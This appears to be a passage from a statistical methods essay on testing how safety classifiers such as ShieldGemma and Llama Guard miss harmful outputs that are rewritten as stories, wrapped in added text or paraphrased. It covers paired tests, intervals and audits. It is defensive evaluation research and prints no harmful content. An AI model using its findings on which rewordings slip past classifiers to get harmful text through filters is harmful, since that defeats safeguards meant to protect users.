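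Making the classifier's verdicts repeatable doesn't reduce sampling error, because the outputs are still chosen at random. Suppose the HarmBench classifier always gave the same verdict on the same text and would miss 40 of the 110 harmful JailbreakBench outputs after they were rewritten as stories. A random draw of 50 would contain about 18 misses on average, but roughly one draw in twenty would contain fewer than 14 or more than 23. If a draw had 18 misses, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate on harmful stories in general, not just those 110, would be 24% to 50%.

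The model that rewrote the outputs also ran at temperature 0, so each output has one story. A different rewriting model would have produced different stories, and confidence intervals computed from these 50 verdicts don't account for that variation.

### What the published rates leave open

The number of misses before the rewrite, *m*₀, and the number after it, *m*₁, determine the margins of the paired table but not its cells. In the earlier notation, *m*₀ = *c* + *d* and *m*₁ = *b* + *d*, where *b* counts new misses, *c* counts recoveries and *d* counts outputs missed both times.

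The overlap *d* cannot be larger than either total. It also cannot be too small, because the outputs missed at least once number *m*₀ + *m*₁ − *d*, and there are only *n* outputs. So

max(0, *m*₀ + *m*₁ − *n*) ≤ *d* ≤ min(*m*₀, *m*₁)

and since *b* = *m*₁ − *d*,

**max(0, m₁ − m₀) ≤ b ≤ min(m₁, n − m₀)**

For the HarmBench classifier, *m*₀ = 6 and *m*₁ = 18, so *b* lies between 12 and 18. It is 12 if the classifier misses the same six outputs again plus 12 new ones, and 18 if it catches those six and misses 18 others.

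| Storytelling (recomputed) | New misses *b* | Recoveries *c* | Induced miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 to 18 | 0 to 6 | 27% to 41% |
| ShieldGemma | 10 to 25 | 0 to 15 | 40% to 100% |
| WildGuard | 5 to 6 | 0 to 1 | 10% to 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0% to 2% |

ShieldGemma's range is so wide because it missed half of the outputs before they were rewritten. Its result for the news style is even more extreme, since misses rose only from 25 to 26 but *b* could be anything from 1 to 25. The published rates are compatible both with a classifier that was barely affected by the change of style and with one that missed every output it had previously caught.

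Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, use the same inequality for image classifiers and note that the width of this range reflects ambiguity in fixed records, not sampling uncertainty. Testing more outputs would not remove that ambiguity, but a file with the individual verdicts on the existing 50 would. Without such a file, a paper can still publish its totals separately for each category of harm. The inequality then applies within each category, and the range from summing the category bounds is never wider than the overall range and is usually narrower.

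### McNemar's test, exact and mid-p

The standard test for a change between two verdicts on the same items is McNemar's, from 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the rewrite had no overall effect on the FNR, an output whose verdict changed would be as likely to be a recovery as a new miss, so each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. Given *b* + *c* discordant pairs, *b* then follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one in the same direction:

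**p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)**

When *b* = *c*, the p-value is 1. For five new misses and no recoveries, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value the exact test can give with five discordant pairs, so reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least six, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction.

At the 5% threshold, the exact test never produces more than 5% false positives, but in small samples it produces far fewer and misses real changes as a result. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which is the same as subtracting that probability once from the two-sided p-value. For a split of five against none, the mid-p value is 0.0625 − 0.03125, or 0.031. An asymptotic version compares (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) with a normal distribution.

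Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of these tests by enumerating every possible table in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the asymptotic test's rate did in 29% of scenarios, reaching at most 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever using the exact test. Arawjo also chose mid-p for small evaluations of language models.

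Applied to both ends of each range, the tests give:

| Storytelling (recomputed) | New misses against recoveries | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 v 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| | 18 v 6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 v 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| | 25 v 15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| WildGuard | 5 v 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| | 6 v 1 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 v 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
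| | 1 v 2 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

The HarmBench classifier's rise in misses is significant whichever outputs it missed. Whether ShieldGemma's rise is significant depends on how its misses before and after rewriting pair up. Its p-value stays below 0.05 with up to 15 new misses by the exact test and up to 17 by mid-p. WildGuard's rise is not significant by the exact test at either extreme of the possible pairings. By mid-p, its significance depends on whether WildGuard missed one particular output both times.

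An output that a classifier misses in one style is probably harder to catch than average, and so more likely to be missed in another. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) treats a correlation of zero or more as the plausible case for paired data. If ShieldGemma's misses before and after were unrelated, the expected number of new misses would be 25 × 35/50, or 17.5. If they were positively related in the sample, there were at most 17 new misses, which gives a mid-p value of at most 0.043. ShieldGemma's rise is therefore probably real, but this conclusion assumes a positive relation, and the unpublished verdicts could have made that assumption unnecessary.

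When a paper reports an exact p-value next to the change in accuracy, readers can often work out how many answers changed in each direction. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions to an email assistant and compared the answers with exact McNemar tests. Indirect wording lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on a set of 400 questions, with p = 0.007. If all 400 questions had a valid indirect version, the net loss was 13 correct answers, and the only split that fits both that loss and the p-value is 17 correct answers lost and 4 gained.

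### Intervals for the size of the change

A p-value does not tell a reader whether the FNR rose by 5 points or by 40. For that, each output can be scored +1 if it is a new miss, −1 if it is a recovery and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in FNR, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its estimated variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean, divided by *n*. The paired Wald interval follows directly:

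(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √([(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*)

It has the same defect as the Wald interval for a single rate, in that it shrinks to a point when there are no discordant pairs. Across 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, Newcombe found that its coverage averaged 85% and was close to zero at its lowest.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, repair it by adding two imaginary outputs, one new miss and one recovery, before applying the formula. This changes *b*, *c* and *n* to *b* + 1, *c* + 1 and *n* + 2. For the HarmBench classifier at 12 against 0, the adjusted shares are 13/52 and 1/52. They differ by 23.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4 points and an interval from 10.4 to 35.7 points. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) uses this adjustment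 for differences in recall, which equal differences in FNR with the sign reversed. In R, the contingencytables function documented under *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* computes the adjusted interval from the four cells.

Newcombe's own interval starts from a Wilson interval for each of the two rates and combines their half-widths, correcting for the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A third option, Toshiro Tango's interval, extends the logic of the Wilson interval to pairs. It contains every change that a score test would not reject. For a change of zero, that test is the asymptotic McNemar test. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended this interval for large changes and Newcombe's approach for small ones. *Paired contrasts*, the manual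 of another R package, ratesci, recommends a skewness-corrected version of Tango's method.

| Rise in FNR, 95% interval in points (recomputed) | Bonett-Price | Newcombe | Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 12 v 0 | 10.4 to 35.7 | 11.3 to 36.5 | 14.3 to 37.4 |
| HarmBench classifier, 18 v 6 | 4.9 to 41.2 | 5.1 to 40.8 | 5.1 to 41.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 10 v 0 | 7.3 to 31.2 | 8.0 to 30.9 | 11.2 to 33.0 |
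| ShieldGemma, 25 v 15 | −4.6 to 43.1 | −4.7 to 42.1 | −4.8 to 42.3 |
| WildGuard, 5 v 0 | −0.01 to 19.2 | 0.3 to 21.6 | 2.2 to 21.4 |
| WildGuard, 6 v 1 | −1.4 to 20.6 | −0.9 to 22.0 | −0.5 to 22.3 |

The choice among the three methods matters much less than the missing pairing. The methods disagree about whether the interval includes zero only for WildGuard at 5 against 0, where the Bonett-Price interval extends past zero by a hundredth of a point. That margin is too small to support a conclusion. WildGuard's FNR on stories probably rose, by between almost nothing and about 20 points.

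One shortcut fails badly. It computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of discordant pairs that are new misses, then multiplies it by the observed number of discordant pairs. With no recoveries, the upper end of the resulting interval always equals the estimate. For the HarmBench classifier, with 12 new misses and no recoveries, the interval would exclude any rise in the miss rate above the measured 24 points. Newcombe found an average coverage of 78% for this method.

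### Coverage of the bootstrap on paired verdicts

Arawjo simulated paired verdicts as well as single rates, with 300 datasets for each combination of conditions. The 95% intervals had this coverage on average:

| Pairs | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 68.4% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Newcombe | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
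| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 pairs. The best of the five that Arawjo tried was the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resample. Bonett-Price intervals were somewhat too wide on average, but their coverage was at least 91.7% in every combination, the highest minimum of any method tested. An interval by May and Johnson was narrower and had better average coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

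The simulated data include many lopsided cases, in which nearly all disagreements go one way. The percentile bootstrap did much better on samples from real benchmarks, with 83.0% coverage at 15 pairs and 95.5% at 100. But a restyling test on a good classifier resembles the lopsided cases. If a rewrite makes the classifier miss 8% of harmful outputs that it used to catch, and catch none that it used to miss, 29% of 15-pair samples will contain no discordant pairs. The bootstrap interval then shrinks to a point at zero, as it does for a single rate when a sample has no misses.

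The bootstrap is also overconfident when recoveries are possible but none appear in the sample. If 50 outputs contain four new misses and no recoveries, only 1.5% of resamples contain no new miss, so the bootstrap interval excludes zero. But if new misses and recoveries were equally likely, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

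Arawjo writes that comparing two conditions by checking whether their separate error bars overlap, as many readers do, "does not answer the question". For example, the Wilson intervals for ShieldGemma's miss rate are 37% to 63% on the original outputs and 56% to 81% on the stories. These overlap by 7 points, but ShieldGemma missed 10 outputs only after they were rewritten and none only before, which gives an exact p-value of 0.002.

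Requiring two 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference. If two independent estimates have the same standard error *s*, their intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92*s* apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so a difference of 2.77*s* is already significant at the 5% level. Requiring a gap between the intervals is equivalent to using a significance threshold of about 0.006.

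When the same outputs are hard in both styles, the two miss rates rise and fall together from sample to sample, so their difference varies less than it would for independent samples. For ShieldGemma, the standard error of the difference is 9.6 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. It falls to 5.7 points if 10 outputs are missed only in one style and none only in the other, and rises to 12.3 points if those counts are 25 and 15. A test for two independent samples ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of 0.04 in both cases, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

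The study also made twelve comparisons, four classifiers in three styles, which makes even its clearest result somewhat less secure than the p-value alone suggests. Storytelling stands out partly because it had the largest effects, and with twelve tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one false positive can be far above 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to 0.0042. The rise in the HarmBench classifier's misses is then significant under the exact test only if the classifier recovered at most one of its six earlier misses. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens each interval so that all of them contain their true values together at least 95% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's Bonett-Price interval then runs from 4.7 to 41.5 points if there were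 12 new misses and none recovered, and from −3.4 to 49.6 points if there were 18 new misses and six recovered.

### Showing that a change is small

Llama Guard 3 missed two of the original outputs and one of the stories. A p-value of 1.0 is not evidence that style has no effect on the classifier, since a test on a handful of outputs would also return a high p-value. A claim of "no meaningful change" needs a different test, one that assumes there is a meaningful change unless the data show otherwise.

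For an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin before seeing the results, which is the largest change that would not matter in practice. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the change is below the positive margin and one for whether it is above the negative margin, and claims equivalence only if both are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margins. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

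*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, applied the procedure to conditions with 530 dialogues each. One pair of conditions differed by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval of −3.6 to 4.7, which supports equivalence at a margin of 5 points. Another pair differed by 2.1 points, with an interval of −2.0 to 6.2, which supports equivalence at a margin of 10 points but not at 5. Neither difference would have been significant in an ordinary test, so that test would not have distinguished the two results. The study used the version for independent samples, whereas a restyling test needs a paired interval.

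For Llama Guard 3 under storytelling, the 90% Bonett-Price interval for the change in miss rate is −7.4 to 3.5 points if there were no new misses and one recovery, and −9.0 to 5.1 points if there were one new miss and two recoveries. Both intervals support the claim that the rate changed by no more than 10 points, but neither supports the same claim for 5 points. WildGuard missed one output before the news-style rewrite and one after. If it missed the same output both times, the interval is −4.5 to 4.5 points, which establishes equivalence at a 5-point margin. If it missed different outputs, the interval is −6.3 to 6.3 points, which does not. The published rates don't show which of these happened.

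A fall in misses is seldom a problem in safety work, so usually only the upper margin matters. Testing against that margin alone is a non-inferiority test, which the function documented in ratesci can run with any margin. For Llama Guard 3, the intervals' upper ends are 3.5 and 5.1 points. One is below a 5-point margin and the other above it, so the result again depends on whether the analysis uses the pairing.

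The margin for a rise in FNR should depend on how the classifier's results will be used. In a safety test, a rise in FNR lowers the measured share of harmful answers by that rise times the true share. If 40% of a chat model's answers are harmful, a 5-point rise in FNR lowers the reported figure by 2 points. A researcher can tolerate that when comparing models that differ by 20 points, but not when ranking models 3 points apart.

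### How many harmful outputs a test of change needs

For a single rate, the required sample depends on the rate itself. For a change, it depends on the size of the change, Δ, and on the share of discordant pairs, ψ = (*b* + *c*)/*n*. If there is no change, the standard error of the estimate is √(ψ/*n*), and if the change is Δ, it is √((ψ − Δ²)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

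**n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − Δ²))² / Δ²**

| Rise in FNR to detect | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |
| 20 points | impossible | 37 | 57 |

The share of discordant pairs cannot be smaller than the change, so one cell is blank. These figures are for the asymptotic test, and the mid-p test needs about the same number of pairs. The exact test needs more. For a change of 15 points, Fagerland and colleagues found that it needed an average of 113 pairs to reach 80% power, compared with 104 for mid-p. They warn that such averages should not replace a calculation for each study. A pilot with a few dozen outputs can give a rough value for ψ, and a cautious researcher will plan for a higher one.

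If the true change is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 8.6 × ψ/δ² outputs, where ψ is the proportion of discordant pairs and δ is the equivalence margin. If 10% of pairs are discordant, that is 86 outputs for a margin of 10 percentage points and 343 for a margin of 5.

By these standards, 50 harmful outputs were enough to detect the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in miss rate but too few for WildGuard. Suppose rewriting harmful outputs as stories makes WildGuard miss an extra 10% of them and catch none that it missed before, which is the easiest kind of 10-point rise to detect. With a sample of 50, the mid-p test would be significant 57% of the time and the exact test 38% of the time.

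Eiras and colleagues had 110 harmful outputs but used only 50, to match the number of safe outputs. That balance makes accuracy and F1 easier to interpret but doesn't improve the FNR estimate. If they had used all 110 and collected new human labels for the 60 extra outputs in each style, the mid-p test would have detected the same 10-point rise 99% of the time.

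## Counting misses only among outputs detected before

The totals that Eiras and colleagues published are consistent with an induced miss rate for ShieldGemma anywhere between 40% and 100%. Gao measures the rate directly by perturbing only the harmful outputs that a classifier has already detected and counting how many it then misses, so every miss counted is new. However, this test gives no information about the outputs that the classifier missed before the perturbation, which are most of the harmful outputs for a weak classifier.

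### Four classifiers and 270 harmful completions

Gao used 596 completions that HarmBench's developers had collected to check their own classifier. Three people labelled each completion, and the majority label was used. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small open chat models from 2024 (Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B), which classified completions using a short written rubric. Gao added text around the detected completions in four ways, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The headline rate counts a completion as missed if the classifier missed at least one of its four versions.

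The paper omits most of the counts, but its rates are precise enough to recover them. Qwen2.5-7B detected 47 harmful completions and had a recall of 0.174. The total number of harmful completions must therefore be 270, because 47/269 rounds to 0.175 and 47/271 to 0.173. The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 0.974, so it detected 263 of them. The published precisions all match these counts, and so do the accuracies, except that the one for Qwen2.5-3B differs by one in the last digit. *SafeRoute* (2025) lists a slightly larger version of the set, with 273 harmful completions among 602.

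| Recomputed from published rates | Detected at baseline | Baseline FNR | Newly missed | Induced miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 | 2.6% | 9 | 3.4% | 2% to 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 | 35.2% | 100 | 57.1% | 50% to 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 | 82.6% | 39 | 83.0% | 70% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 | 94.1% | 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% |

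The number of detected items would vary between samples, but this does not invalidate the Wilson interval. If the 270 completions are a random sample of harmful completions, the 47 that Qwen2.5-7B detected are a random sample of the ones it can detect. In a separate test that used the HarmBench classifier's weights, the classifier missed 21 of 30 items it had previously detected. The published interval of 54% to 86% matches the Wald formula, while the Wilson formula gives 52% to 83%.

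The HarmBench classifier had an advantage at baseline. According to *HarmBench* (2024), its developers tuned the prompts that produced its training labels to score well on this same set of completions, and they tracked its accuracy on them through 15 rounds of training. Its recall on unfamiliar completions may be lower. By contrast, Gao did not tune the chat models' rubric and acknowledges that its wording may explain part of their low recall.

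The two papers' error counts for the classifier also differ, and the gap is unexplained. *HarmBench* reports 41 errors on about 600 completions, while Gao's figures imply 59. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but its verdicts differed from the benchmark's stored ones on only about eight completions, too few to explain the 18 extra errors. The reference labels or the stored verdicts must therefore differ from those behind the published 41.

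### Why weak classifiers look fragile

The 16 harmful completions that Qwen2.5-3B detected before the perturbation were probably among the easiest in the set to detect, yet it missed all 16 afterward. It may have detected even these by only a small margin.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmful items follow a normal distribution, and the perturbation lowers every score by one standard deviation. The new misses are then the items that were less than one standard deviation above the threshold. If the threshold is *t* standard deviations above the mean score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the induced miss rate is

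**(Φ(t + 1) − Φ(t)) / (1 − Φ(t))**

The denominator is the baseline recall, so each classifier's recall determines *t*:

| | Baseline recall | Induced miss rate in the model | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 15% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 91% | 100% |

The same drop in scores produces an induced miss rate of 15% in a classifier with high recall and 91% in one with very low recall. The measured rates of the three chat models are close to what this drop alone would produce. For example, if the true rate were 91%, a test on 16 items would show 16 misses about 23% of the time. The chat models' spread from 57% to 100% is therefore weak evidence that the added text affected Qwen2.5-3B more than Phi-3.5-mini. The HarmBench classifier's high recall alone would not explain its low rate, because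 the upper end of its confidence interval is 6%, well below 15%.

The model's assumptions were chosen for convenience and are untested, and the measured rates count the worst of four versions. But a similar effect will appear with many other score distributions, because a classifier with very low recall usually has few harmful items far above its threshold. Researchers who have the scores can check this directly by comparing each classifier's average change in score, divided by the spread of its scores.

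### Comparing classifiers on different items

Each induced miss rate in the study comes from a different set of completions, so the rates are harder to compare. In principle, the HarmBench classifier could look robust only because the 263 completions it detected are ones that any classifier would still detect with the added text.

For Phi-3.5-mini, the counts rule this out. The HarmBench classifier missed only seven completions at baseline, so it detected at least 168 of the 175 that Phi detected. Of these 168 shared completions, the HarmBench classifier newly missed at most 9 (5%). Phi newly missed at least 93 (55%), even if all seven completions outside the shared set were among its 100 new misses. The same reasoning can't rule it out for Qwen2.5-3B, because the shared set could contain as few as nine completions, and the HarmBench classifier could have newly missed all nine.

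Gao also recommends dedicated classifiers over chat models for scoring, but the evidence for this is limited, because Gao tested only one dedicated classifier, on a set that its developers had used to refine it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested two dedicated classifiers and several chat models on 300 harmful replies with six perturbations that also left the harmful content unchanged. The dedicated classifier Llama Guard 4 had an induced miss rate of 12.3% under one perturbation, while the chat model Claude Haiku 4.5 never went above 0.4% under any of them. Changing the wording of the rubric lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate under one perturbation from 19.9% to 1.7%. The choice of model and rubric therefore seems to matter more than whether developers trained the model specifically as a safety classifier.

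### The recoveries that nobody counted

Multiplying the induced miss rate by the baseline recall gives the new misses as a share of all harmful items. Ranking by this share changes the order of Gao's classifiers. Qwen2.5-3B has the highest induced miss rate, but its 16 new misses are 6% of the harmful completions, compared with 37% for Phi's 100 new misses.

For someone using Qwen2.5-3B to score a safety test, the harmful outputs it misses before any perturbation are the larger problem. It flagged 18 of the 596 completions, or 3%, although human annotators had labelled 45% harmful. Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the classifier's precision to remove false alarms, and notes that this does not correct for low recall. Here, that adjustment would lower the rate from 3% to 2.7%, further from the annotators' 45%.

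The FNR after the perturbation also depends on recoveries. For the headline rate, a recovery is a completion that the classifier missed in its original form but detected in all four altered versions. Gao did not perturb the baseline misses, so the number of recoveries *c* can be anything from 0 to *m*₀, the number of baseline misses. With *b* new misses and *n* harmful items, the perturbed FNR is (*b* + *m*₀ − *c*)/*n*.

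| Recomputed | Baseline FNR | Possible perturbed FNR | Possible change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 2.6% | 3.3% to 5.9% | +0.7 to +3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2% | 37.0% to 72.2% | +1.9 to +37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 14.4% to 97.0% | −68.1 to +14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.1% | 5.9% to 100% | −88.1 to +5.9 |

The low ends for the two Qwen models are hard to believe because they would require the models to detect, after the perturbation, every completion they had missed before it. Some such recoveries are possible, though, and Zhou and colleagues show how much they can matter. They report the same conditional rate as Gao, but they perturbed all 300 harmful replies and published many of the counts for replies that went from detected to missed and from missed to detected.

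Llama Guard 4 detected 277 of these replies in their original form, an FNR of 7.7%. Under one perturbation it newly missed 34 and recovered one, so its FNR rose to 18.7%. Under a second perturbation it had no new misses and 16 recoveries, so its FNR fell to 2.3%. The induced miss rate for the second perturbation is 0.0% and doesn't reflect this improvement, because it excludes recoveries. The recovery rate was 16 of 23, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 84%.

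Recoveries can also weaken the evidence for a rise in FNR. Under one perturbation, GPT-4o-mini newly missed 14 of the 291 replies it had detected, an induced miss rate of 4.8%. But it also recovered five of the nine it had missed, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.064. A perturbation that shifts scores at random, with no overall tendency, will still produce a positive induced miss rate, because the rate cannot be negative.

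### Three ways to repair the comparison

The simplest fix is to report the baseline FNR alongside the induced miss rate. Gao reports recall, which gives the baseline FNR and made it possible to calculate the ranges of possible FNRs in the table above. Those ranges are narrow when the baseline FNR is low, so this fix is nearly enough for the HarmBench classifier but helps little with the Qwen models.

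Some researchers also report an accuracy that counts baseline errors as errors after the perturbation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, measures success only on items that a model classified correctly, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary errors. It then reports accuracy over all items, with the attack applied only to the correctly classified ones. For harmful items, one minus that accuracy is the upper end of the perturbed FNR range, which is 72.2% for Phi. This is the relevant figure if an attacker can choose between the original and altered forms, because an item that gets through unaltered needs no change. If every item arrives altered, it overestimates the FNR whenever there are recoveries.

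Another fix is to compare classifiers only on items that all of them detected. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 image classifiers on the same 1,000 images, leaving out, for each model, the images it misclassified. They then repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and got consistent results. Using shared items removes differences between item sets, but the shared set can be no larger than the set the weakest model detected. Gao's four classifiers can share at most 16 detected completions, and possibly none. The shared items are also likely to be easier than average, and restricting the comparison to them does not remove the threshold effect, since one classifier may score them far above its threshold and another only just above it.

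Perturbing every harmful item is better than either, because it gives the full paired table. In Gao's study, this would have taken about 2,300 more classifier verdicts, four for each of the 579 cases in which a classifier had missed a completion at baseline. The completions already had human labels and the added text left the harmful content in place, so the extra verdicts would have required mostly computing time. A researcher who perturbs every item can still report the induced miss rate as the main result, with recoveries beside it.

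### When the perturbation removes the harm

All these calculations assume that the perturbed items are still harmful, so every "safe" verdict is a real miss. This assumption probably holds in Gao's study because the added text left the harmful content unchanged. The labelling rules in *HarmBench* also count a completion with caveats as harmful if it still fulfils the request.

Gao nevertheless had two annotators independently label a random sample of 80 flipped completions. They agreed on 75. On review, the other five all still contained the harmful content, and in two the added text had misled the dissenting annotator. So all 80 were still harmful, and the lower Wilson limit is 95%. If the five disputed completions counted as no longer harmful, the share would be 94%, with an interval of 86% to 97%.

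In a calibration test before labelling, the annotators recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 harmful control items. An audit that looks for lost harm also needs harmless controls, because an annotator who labels everything harmful would pass this test and never find a changed label, but Gao gives no result for harmless controls. The paper also doesn't break down the 80 audited completions by classifier. The HarmBench classifier accounts for only 9 of the 164 cases in which a classifier missed at least one version of a completion, so a random sample of 80 would probably include only a few of its misses.

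That matters because changed labels distort low miss rates most. Suppose a share *λ* of the perturbed items lose their harm and the classifier correctly labels all of them safe. If its true induced miss rate on the remaining items is *m*, the test will show

**measured rate = λ + (1 − λ) × m**

| True induced miss rate | 1% of labels changed | 5% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
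| 2% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% |

If 5% of labels change, the measured miss rate is more than triple a true rate of 2% but close to a true rate of 50%. The first term is smaller if the classifier still flags some of the items that are no longer harmful.

An audit can correct the estimate, but it has to cover both the items that the classifier newly missed and those it still flagged. Let *r* be the measured rate, *f* the share of apparent misses that are no longer harmful, and *g* the same share among items still flagged. Removing the changed items from both groups gives

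**corrected rate = r(1 − f) / (r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − g))**

For Phi-3.5-mini, setting *f* to the audit's upper limit of 4.6% and *g* to zero lowers the rate only from 57% to 56%. An *f* of 19% would lower it to 52%.

A share of 19% is realistic for perturbations that alter the harmful text itself. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected attacks that replaced words or characters in toxic comments a classifier had detected. In about 81% of the successful attacks they audited, human raters still judged the comment toxic. The raters might not have called some of the other 19% toxic before the attack either, so an audit should include unaltered items as a control. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human judgements of this kind to estimate a "real" attack success rate alongside the automatic one.

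Changed labels are usually more common among apparent misses than among other perturbed items, because a good classifier responds when the meaning changes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), paid crowdworkers changed words in 170 film reviews to mislead a sentiment classifier, and were told to preserve the meaning. They succeeded with 49% of the reviews. Independent raters found the original sentiment intact in 58% of those reviews and in 90% of the rest. Counting only the reviews with intact sentiment lowers the success rate from 49% to 38%. An audit of a random sample of all the altered reviews would have found changed labels in about 26%, compared with 42% among the successes, so applying the overall figure to the successes would remove too few of them.

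Audits sometimes find that the original label was wrong. Zhou and colleagues took their labels from a classifier and had people check 100 changed verdicts. All 44 changes on replies labelled harmful were real misses. Ten of the 56 changes on replies labelled safe were not errors, because those replies had contained usable harmful content from the start.

For a classifier with few new misses, the researcher can audit every one. The HarmBench classifier had only nine completions to check, and a few changed labels would distort its low rate the most. For a classifier with many, the researcher can audit a sample. If no labels in the sample changed, the upper Wilson limit on the share changed is 16% for 20 audited flips and 4.6% for 80. These limits apply to the group from which the researcher drew the sample, so an audit pooled across classifiers doesn't give a limit for each one.

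## Several paraphrases of each output

Gao's headline rate counts a completion as missed if the classifier misses any of its four altered versions. Pinneri and Louizos apply a similar rule to paraphrases, so one changed verdict is enough for an original to count as flipped. A small language model wrote answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a public dataset on hate speech, and then paraphrased each answer several times. The same model discarded paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. Six classifiers scored every text from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the verdict switching at 0.5. The table splits the flip rates by the classifier's score for the original:

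| Share of originals flipped | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | Ambiguous (in between) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 0.80% | 76.92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 0.06% | 23.55% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 0.49% | 51.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 0.25% | 83.33% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 0.58% | 50.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 0.77% | 48.58% |

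Paraphrasing appears to overturn about half of confident "unsafe" verdicts and almost no confident "safe" ones, but these rates depend on how many paraphrases each original had, which the paper does not report. The "unsafe" rate also seems to be based on very few answers.

### Average and worst-of-several miss rates

Suppose a classifier reads five paraphrases of each of ten harmful outputs and misses 5 of the 50 texts. Its average miss rate is 10%. The share of outputs it misses at least once could be anywhere from 10%, if all five missed texts paraphrase the same output, to 50%, if each paraphrases a different one.

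The average rate is the relevant figure when a filter receives each harmful text once, in whatever wording it arrives. The worst-of-several rate matters more when someone can keep rewording a text until a version gets through.

Let θ be the chance that the classifier misses a random paraphrase of a given output, and let *q* be the average of θ over all outputs. With *m* paraphrases each, the share of outputs missed at least once is one minus the average of (1 − θ)^*m*. If θ is the same for every output, misses are independent and the share is

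**1 − (1 − q)^m**

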